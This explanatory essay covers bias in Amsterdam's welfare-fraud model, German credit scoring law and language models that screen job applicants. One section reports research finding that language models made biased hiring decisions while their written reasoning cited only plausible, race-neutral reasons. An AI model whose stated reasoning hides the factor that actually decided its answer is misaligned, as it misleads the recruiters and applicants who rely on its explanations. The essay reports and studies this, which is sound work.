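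Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may arrive late during an investigation. More than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding real problems. It also wanted to avoid overpaying people who would then have to repay the money, which Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes as the main purpose. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

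For Smart Check, Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose calculation people can follow. The model learns how many points to give for each value of each characteristic, and sometimes for pairs of characteristics. It adds up the points and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

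With invented points, suppose an applicant gets +0.5 for assets, +0.4 for addresses and −0.6 for previous benefits. The total is 0.3, and the standard conversion gives

1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)) ≈ 0.57,

so the model flags the application. If one of the addresses is a clerical error and correcting it lowers the points for addresses to +0.2, the score drops to about 0.52 and the flag disappears. A civil servant in the childcare scheme could not have found such an error from the score.

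The city left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. But it trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city consulted, warns that such data carry caseworkers' biases into new models.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council's criticism led the city to drop age and use fewer variables. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

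### Measuring and correcting the bias

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version.

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
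| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam judged fairness by the second row of the table because it wanted wrongful investigations to fall equally on each group. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but among people with nothing to investigate, they were 70 per cent more likely. The figures imply that staff found nothing to investigate in about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants but only 40 per cent of the others, so the same number of wrongful flags per 100 applicants is spread over fewer innocent people in the non-Dutch group. On the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse. The dispute over COMPAS involved the same conflict between measures.

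People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model, and found that the caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the first model was more biased than the caseworkers.

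To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. The developers could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83. Among applicants who did not need investigating, they would count each Western applicant as 0.83 cases and each non-Western applicant as 1.25. Each group then counts as 50 cases that needed investigating and 50 that did not, so a characteristic that only indicates a non-Western nationality no longer helps the model predict who needs investigating. The city had to use applicants' nationality to calculate these weights.

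After the correction, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate when tested on past applications, and the same was true of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap. The difference between groups in the share of flags that were wrong also grew.

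### The live pilot

Amsterdam then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, this took place between June and August 2023. This time, investigators followed up on the flagged applications. The differences between groups reversed.

| More often wrongly flagged | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Not Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
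| Reweighted model, past applications | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to have a real problem than those caseworkers flagged. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. In the training data, more than half the cases needed investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of all applicants. Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of the cases that need investigating and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the rest. Its flags are right 67 per cent of the time if half of all cases need investigating, but only about 13 per cent of the time if 7 per cent do. A higher threshold could have reduced wrongful flags.

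The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for some of it. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women. That is 22 per cent more women than men, but a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in twelve even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. Lighthouse Reports calls the difference by nationality substantial, so chance is perhaps a less likely explanation for it.

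Another problem is that the city relied on its staff to decide which flags were wrongful. If they found fault more readily with migrants, fewer flags on migrants would count as wrongful, and the model would seem biased against Dutch applicants even if it was not. In the test of caseworkers, their apparent bias against Dutch nationals could likewise partly reflect harsher judgements of everyone else. The city acknowledged that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

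In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but Groot Wassink thought it would be very hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias to the city council. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

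### Failed design or successful test

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had called Smart Check "fundamentally a bad idea" despite its safeguards. He doubted that officials should use data about people's past to judge what they will do. He also warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes.

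The size of the pilot supports that warning. Dividing people by sex, nationality (Dutch or foreign), whether they have children and three age bands gives 24 groups. With 1,600 applications, the average group has about 67 people. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of them, the city would have about ten wrongful flags per group, enough to detect only a very large bias.

Openness did not prevent the failure either. Before the pilot, the city published an entry in the government's Algorithm Register. *Researchworthiness*, its English version, describes the model as better than staff at spotting applications worth investigating, and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot contradicted the claim about performance and cast serious doubt on the one about equality. Readers of the entry would have understood the project well but been misled about how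 it would perform.

The other reading is that the testing worked. The city tried the model on a limited number of people, compared the results with its stated aims and stopped within months. It also let outsiders check its work. Parents in the childcare scheme had no comparable protection. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent tests for city staff to run and received the totals. This required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all its earlier results, but the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

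The evidence supports this second reading of the testing, but it gives little reason to think that another year would have produced a fair model, nor does it show that a fair model is impossible. A better pilot would have randomly assigned some applications to caseworkers and others to the model, without telling investigators which had flagged each application. Instead, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two over the same months.

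After the pilot stopped, caseworkers went back to doing the screening. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, points out that returning to them was also a decision, because the city's own analysis had found them biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminated, but never wanted the model as a remedy.

### Using a score to offer help

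De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Such a model could make just as many mistakes. Suppose 70 out of 1,000 residents are missing out, and the model again finds 60 per cent of them and wrongly picks 30 per cent of everyone else. The city would then write to 42 people who qualify and 279 who do not. Those 279 people could throw the letter away, whereas in a fraud check they might have to hand over their bank records.

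Bias would still matter, mainly because of the 28 people the model misses. If most of them were migrants, migrants would get less help than others, though they would be no worse off than if the city had sent no letters.

The lower risk depends on how officials use the list. Childcare benefits were also meant to help, but paying them in advance left families with debts. A letter inviting someone to apply is safer than an automatic payment that the city may later reclaim. The city would also have to keep the list from fraud investigators and tell people which files it had combined to compile it. Good intentions are a poor guide to the risk, since Amsterdam had also described Smart Check as a way to protect people from debt.

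### What Dutch authorities have done since

After the parliamentary inquiry, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused in the childcare scandal. Amnesty objected that the scheme offered no effective redress for the discrimination itself. By 2021, some families faced years of delay.

Public bodies now describe many of their algorithms in the national register, but checks on how they use them have found serious problems. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) audited nine government algorithms and found that only three met its standards. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes discriminatory risk profiling by DUO, the agency that pays student grants, along with a lack of proactive oversight and the first steps towards redress.

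Cities have similar problems. Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) reports that the city's staff do not apply internal guidelines consistently and mostly fail to follow up on the risks they identify. It recommends more central control and making ethics assessments less optional. Bits of Freedom's *AVG Onderzoek* (2025), which examined the ten largest municipalities, urged them to ask whether they need an algorithm at all before introducing one, since even one that only supports staff can have far-reaching effects. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026). The EU's AI Act lists the assessment of benefit claims as a high-risk use.

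Amsterdam has ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, according to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser. A 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, sets out plans to lower fines, stop treating people who make small mistakes as fraudsters and regard an application as a request for help. These changes would reduce the harm of a wrongful investigation, whether a caseworker or an AI system selects the applicant. According to the letter, a second employee checks every decision on an application. That should catch some individual errors, but it won't correct a bias that both employees share. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

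## Credit scores and the right to an explanation

A credit score predicts how reliably someone will pay their bills. Germany's largest credit agency, SCHUFA, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). For years SCHUFA kept its method secret, so when a bank turned people down, they could not tell whether the cause was a false record, an unfair criterion or a real risk. Two judgments of the EU's highest court have given them a right to an explanation.

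### One score, many thresholds

Credit scoring assumes that a person will behave as similar people have. A developer takes the records of past customers, marks who paid and who did not, and uses a statistical program to estimate how strongly each characteristic is associated with non-payment. The developer then converts the results into points, often scaled so that each increase of a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment.

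Suppose that at 600 points 20 people pay for each one who does not, and that every 50 points doubles the odds. At a score of S, the odds are then

20 × 2^((S − 600)/50) to 1.

Each company that buys the score picks its own threshold. If an online shop earns €10 on every customer who pays and loses €100 on every one who does not, it breaks even at odds of 10 to 1, or 550 points. A bank that earns €500 on a good loan and loses €20,000 on a bad one needs odds of 40 to 1, or 650 points. A woman with 620 points can buy shoes on credit from the shop but cannot get a loan from the bank, although about 26 out of 27 people with her score would repay.

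Tenants in Germany also need an up-to-date credit report, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*. A landlord with 40 applicants can take the one with the highest score without setting a threshold. A false record of an unpaid bill could therefore lead a shoe shop, a lender and a landlord to reject the same person. She can pay for the shoes in advance, but if every landlord sees the false record, she may not find anywhere to live.

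### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

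The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information, and the bank could not have provided it, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

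The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *Case C‑634/21* in December 2023. The judges held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. They relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

The legal status of a score therefore depends on how the lender later uses it. If a bank's staff examine each applicant's circumstances and often lend to people with low scores, the score may not count as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was less clear whether a score was a decision than whether the other legal conditions applied, and that the court settled this from the description of how lenders behave. But a rejected applicant rarely knows how much weight the lender gave the score.

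This problem reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in October 2026. Four people wanted SCHUFA to tell them more about their scores. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), SCHUFA had given one of them a table of the scores it had sent to companies over the past year. For enquiries from a single bank, his stated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, with no explanation of the difference.

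ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the judges overturned all four rulings of a Dresden court and sent the cases back. According to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), the key question is whether a company's decision depended decisively on the score. But applicants may not need the bank's internal files to prove this. Pfitzer explains that a refusal soon after SCHUFA sent the score can be enough.

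Reporters disagreed about who had won. taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026) reported that SCHUFA must become more transparent, while Nicolas's headline said the court had sided with the data collectors. Both readings are reasonable, since the court made it easier to prove that a score was used but made the fuller explanation depend on a contract being at stake. Beata Hubrig's comment is titled *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts", 2026). The contract condition makes the ruling less helpful to someone who wants to understand their score before looking for a flat.

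### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested her credit standing was very good.

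In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had to explain more. The agency provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert said she would need her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

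In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and a company cannot refuse to give one on the grounds that its model is complex. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

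Even a short formula would have helped CK very little unless she also knew which values the agency entered and what score the phone company required. The explanation is supposed to let her contest the decision, so she needs to know what to dispute.

If the agency wants to protect its trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what to disclose by weighing the interests of both sides in each case. The CJEU ruled that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied people access whenever that would reveal a trade secret. A judge might, for example, show CK the value she received for each factor but keep the rest of the formula secret so that competitors cannot copy it.

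In the Loomis case, neither the defendant nor the judge could see how COMPAS weighed the defendant's answers. Under the CJEU's approach, at least the judge can see the method used. That access matters because a simple explanation may be wrong, and CK had good reason to suspect hers was. If a court keeps part of the method secret, she has to rely on officials to check that the explanation matches what the agency did.

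### A true explanation can hide bias

Suppose an online lender requires 600 points and refuses Eva, who has 570. The table shows how her score is calculated and how many points some other answers would have earned.

| | Eva | Points | Alternative | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 300 | | 300 |
| Monthly income | €2,000 | 90 | €2,500 | 120 |
| Last missed payment | 8 months ago | 60 | Over a year ago | 100 |
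| Other loans | Two | 80 | One | 95 |
| Postcode | Area with many defaults | 40 | Average area | 70 |

The lender could tell her that she was 30 points short. With an income of €2,500 instead of €2,000, she would have reached 600 and got the loan. She would also have got it if her last missed payment had been more than a year ago, but paying off one of her loans would not have been enough.

If Eva has never missed a payment, she now knows which entry to dispute. If she has, she can apply again in a few months. The lender has told her nothing about the rest of its model, so its trade secrets are fairly safe.

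The explanation is true but leaves out the postcode. Eva would also have reached 600 points if she lived in an average area. Suppose 80 per cent of applicants from an ethnic minority live in areas with many defaults, compared with 20 per cent of other applicants. The postcode then lowers minority applicants' scores by an average of 0.8 × 30 = 24 points, and other applicants' scores by an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 points.

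Mentioning the postcode would be more honest, but Eva would still learn only that her address lowered her score by 30 points. She would not learn that the postcode lowers the scores of people of her ethnicity by 18 points more on average, because her explanation shows only how her own score would change if her data were different. To find the bias, somebody has to compare groups of applicants, and then check whether the postcode predicts anything about Eva that her own income and payment record do not.

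An individual explanation can expose bias when the model uses a protected characteristic directly. In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled against a credit company that had refused a man credit for an online purchase. The company's scoring gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

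### Are scores fairer than loan officers?

Much of the evidence on bias in lending comes from the United States, where most mortgage lenders have to report their applicants' race to the government. European lenders usually do not record ethnicity, which makes it difficult to draw a comparison like the one in Eva's case.

Real models also use proxies like her postcode. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts's attorney general. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Under such a model, a graduate who had always paid on time could lose points because others from the same college had defaulted.

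Language models can treat applicants differently even when their finances are identical. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues varied the race and credit score on real mortgage applications and asked several models for a recommendation. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions removed the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap. This was an experiment on models that newer ones have since replaced, so it does not measure how often lenders discriminate in this way.

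Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for groups that banks have historically underserved, mainly because their credit files contain less information. A score based on little information cannot distinguish a reliable payer with a short history from an unreliable one. They estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approvals between these groups and other applicants.

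More sophisticated models do not necessarily help. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, compared machine learning with traditional statistical models for predicting mortgage default. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from a switch to machine learning.

But without a score, a loan officer has to decide, which may be worse. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied a British lender that assigned applications to its staff almost at random. Among borrowers who were only just approved, immigrants and older people were more profitable than the rest, which suggests that staff had held them to a stricter standard. A rule based on a model's predictions of long-term profit would have eliminated this bias and earned the lender more money.

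Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that US banks lent more to Black-owned businesses under a pandemic loan programme after automating their processing. The lenders bore no credit risk on these loans, so the result is stronger evidence about human bias in handling applications than about the fairness of credit scores.

There is a good case for replacing a loan officer's discretion with a score, provided that someone tests the score for bias. Testing matters even more if every bank buys the same score, because an applicant it treats unfairly would meet the same problem at any other bank.

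### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026. The old system used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat. The new one uses twelve, each worth points towards a total between 100 and 999. SCHUFA says banks, phone companies and shops all use this score and see the same number as the consumer. It also offers a tool that explains the formula so people can calculate their own score.

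This is a large improvement on the broad description that OQ received. But people who know how many points they lose on a criterion may still think it unfair. Between March and May 2026, consumer advice centres heard from a man who had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, but a score of only 695. Others complained of losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. Some still could not get a specific answer from SCHUFA about why their rating had fallen. vzbv selected especially striking cases, so the cases do not show how common these problems are.

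SCHUFA says it does not use age, origin, sex or name as criteria, according to Biallo (2026). But one person complained that it considers the age of someone's oldest credit card. A 22-year-old cannot have had a card for 15 years, so this criterion partly stands in for age, much as Eva's postcode stood in for ethnicity. Publishing the criterion at least lets people notice this and argue about it.

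### What Germany now bans

A new German law on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. For the scores it covers, the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) bans the use of age, sex, names, addresses, data from social networks and payments into and out of bank accounts. Some agencies have used first names to guess people's ages, according to the data protection authorities' website Virtuelles Datenschutzbüro.

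The old law allowed agencies to use addresses in credit scores as long as they also used other data. An agency could comply by adding one minor criterion to a score based almost entirely on where people lived. The parliamentary committee behind the change concluded that this rule was easy to get round and took too little account of the risk of discrimination (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026). Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, objected to a ban without exceptions. Companies may still use addresses to detect fraud.

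On request, agencies must tell people which of their data and which criteria went into a score, how much weight the most important criteria carried, what the score means and who received it. They must keep this information for a year. People can also contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide instead. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud, and adds its own right to an explanation.

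The bans apply directly only to automated decisions, although agencies should take them into account in other scoring too, according to Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a statement by the German data protection authorities. The GDPR's exception for explicit consent also remains. During the committee's debate, the far-right party AfD predicted that borrowers would agree to the use of banned data to get better terms. The party also opposed the law for other reasons, but this warning is fair, because someone who urgently needs a loan would find it hard to refuse.

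The ban on using bank payments could also hurt some loan applicants. Lawmakers wanted to protect privacy, since a bank statement reveals a great deal about how someone lives. But it can also show that a young person who has never borrowed money pays the rent on time every month. Blattner and Nelson's findings suggest that people with short credit histories most need scores to include more information. Other rules may still require lenders to check an applicant's income, which could make up for some of the lost information.

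### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it has to state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

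If the refusal was based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it has to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. OQ would have received much of this without having to prove how strongly the lender had relied on her score.

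Eva's notice might list "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations". The lender would not have to tell her that another €500 a month would have been enough, so in this respect the notice is less useful than the explanation the CJEU suggested. But under the official commentary on the rules, the lender could not leave out any main reason for the refusal, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. If Eva's postcode was one of the main reasons, the lender would have to say so.

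## Language models that screen job applicants

An American lender has to tell people why it refused them credit, but an employer can usually reject a job application without giving a reason. More than 80 per cent of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). An employer can buy software made for hiring or give CVs to a general-purpose language model, the kind that applicants use to improve their writing. Such a model may treat groups equally in a simple test but favour some of them when it is given more information about the employer.

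### From polishing a CV to ranking its author

If a bookkeeper asks a chatbot to polish her CV and it changes "led a team of six" to "helped a team of six", she can see the mistake and undo it.

Farah then applies for a job, and the recruiter asks the same model to summarise her CV in three lines. The summary might not mention that she led a team. Farah will never see the summary, so she can't object, but the recruiter still has to form an opinion of her and may open the full CV.

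The risk is much higher if the recruiter has 400 CVs and asks the model for the best 20. A small bias could rank Farah 25th, and nobody would read her application. The employer would never find out how good she was, just as a bank never learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. The EU's AI Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use.

The same bias also takes away a larger share of a group's interviews when there are fewer places. Suppose scores in two groups follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points, but the model takes 2 points off everyone in one group. If the employer sets a threshold for interviews that half of the other group passes, 42 per cent of the penalised group pass it. If only 10 per cent of the other group pass, about 7 per cent of the penalised group do. The penalty reduces that group's interviews by 16 per cent in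 the first case and 31 per cent in the second.

### The same CV under two names

Researchers measure such a bias much as they did in the medical tests, by giving the model two copies of a CV under names that suggest different groups. Economists first used this method with real employers. In 2003 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that CVs with names such as Emily and Greg received about 50 per cent more callbacks than comparable CVs with names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

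If the model answers yes or no to each copy, only the pairs with different answers affect the result:

gap = (pairs where only A gets a yes − pairs where only B gets a yes) / all pairs.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models on pairs of applications that were identical except that one came from a man and the other from a woman. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. These figures imply about 48,000 pairs, so the model gave both applicants the same answer about 95 per cent of the time. A recruiter who tried a few dozen pairs would probably not notice the gap.

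An influential early study found a much clearer pattern. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three language models that turn a text into a vector, as face matching does with a photograph, and used them to rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. Names associated with white people came out significantly ahead in 85.1 per cent of the comparisons, and women's names in only 11.1 per cent. These percentages show how often a group had an advantage, not how large it was. Most later studies tested chatbots, which are a different kind of model.

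### Bias that appears only with realistic details

By 2025, researchers had found that a sentence telling a chatbot to ignore race and gender removed most of the bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this still worked when the prompt was more like one from a real employer.

They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). The material included real CVs from IT workers, with the names changed to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. The main results are averages over all four.

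In the simple version, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's racial gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, and the three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. With an 11-point gap, a model that invited 40 of 100 white candidates to an interview would invite 51 of 100 Black candidates with identical CVs.

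All the biases that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The direction was the same when the researchers used details from General Motors and the software company Palantir. Meta's careers page includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have led the models to favour minorities. But when the researchers deleted all such phrases, gaps of a similar size remained.

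Other changes to the prompt had effects that an employer could hardly have predicted. When the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under this instruction, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.) An employer might well test a prompt, find it fair, and later add a line about high standards that could bring the gap back.

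Removing names did not solve the problem either. In another experiment, nameless CVs mentioned membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. A college also indicates prestige and region, so race may not explain the whole difference.

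The experiments left out parts of real hiring. The prompts typically had no detailed job description, and the tests covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women.

### Reasons that never mention race

An employer may not be able to catch the bias by reading a model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined explanations from conditions where the decisions were measurably biased. They searched for words about race and gender, had GPT-4o review the explanations too, and found none that mentioned either characteristic.

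The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the candidate's name changed the model's decision for 63 CVs. None of its reasoning in these cases mentioned race or gender.

Most CVs contain reasons both to invite and to reject the applicant. Suppose Farah has six years of experience but has never used the company's accounting software. If a model invites her, its explanation can cite her experience, and if it rejects her, its explanation can cite the software. Either fact is true, so the explanation looks sensible to a recruiter who sees only one version of the CV. The bias becomes visible only when the decision is compared with the model's decision on the same CV under another name.

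A single changed decision doesn't prove that race or gender caused the change, because models can also react to trivial changes in wording. But random reactions would favour each group about equally often, and the changed decisions repeatedly favoured the same groups. Karvonen and Marks suspect that written reasoning is more reliable for hard problems that a model can solve only step by step. A model can judge a CV without those steps and still produce a plausible argument for its decision.

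This limits how much a right to an explanation can help job applicants. Eva's credit explanation was at least true, although it left out her postcode. A language model's account of a rejection may leave out the factor that decided it, and neither the recruiter nor the applicant could tell.

### Removing the signal inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to change the models themselves. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each of its layers. Characteristics such as gender often correspond to a direction in these numbers. The researchers calculated the average activations for texts about white people and for similar texts about Black people, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction for race. They did the same for gender.

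While the model read a CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. Write v for the activations, u for a direction of length 1, and b for the midpoint. The edited activations are

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction.

In an invented example, a model represents a CV as two numbers. The first carries the signal for race and the second carries everything else. The same CV gives (5, 2) with one name and (1, 2) with another. Setting the first number to the midpoint, 3, turns both into (3, 2), so the model can no longer treat them differently. In a real model, the signal is spread over thousands of numbers, and the researchers made the correction at every layer.

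In the four open models, this correction usually reduced the gaps that instructions had failed to remove to below 1 percentage point, and always kept them below 2.5. The directions came from artificial texts that stated race and gender explicitly, but the correction also reduced the gaps between colleges. This is the best evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college.

The models lost little of their general ability. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, and the smaller Gemma-3 model lost the most. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

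Most employers could not make this correction themselves, because it requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that rent out commercial models generally do not provide. The correction also covers only the characteristics that someone has thought to look for, and Karvonen and Marks did not test age, disability or pregnancy.

### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Wilson and Caliskan found an advantage for white people and men, while Karvonen and Marks found one for Black people and women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that the choice of model partly explains the difference. The table gives the gender gap for five of the paper's thirteen models.

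| Model | Gender gap, percentage points | Favoured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.92 | Men |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.11 | No measurable difference |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.03 | No measurable difference |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −2.12 | Women |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5.80 | Women |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the thirteen models that favoured men, and the only one that favoured white candidates. Models that leaned more towards women tended to lean more towards Black candidates too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* takes this as a sign that both preferences were shifted by developers' later training, which is meant to make models behave well. That would fit the results of Karvonen and Marks, but a correlation across thirteen models can't establish the cause.

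The results also depend on the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash has no gender gap in the table, but it was one of the models that favoured women when Karvonen and Marks used different prompts with realistic details. The wording of the job advertisement may also have an effect. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in advertisements from 1 to 10. When the advertisement contained coded language suggesting some people were unwelcome, Black personas gave the lowest ratings, about 6.8 for both women and men. This measures how models imagine people would react, so it is only indirect evidence about screening.

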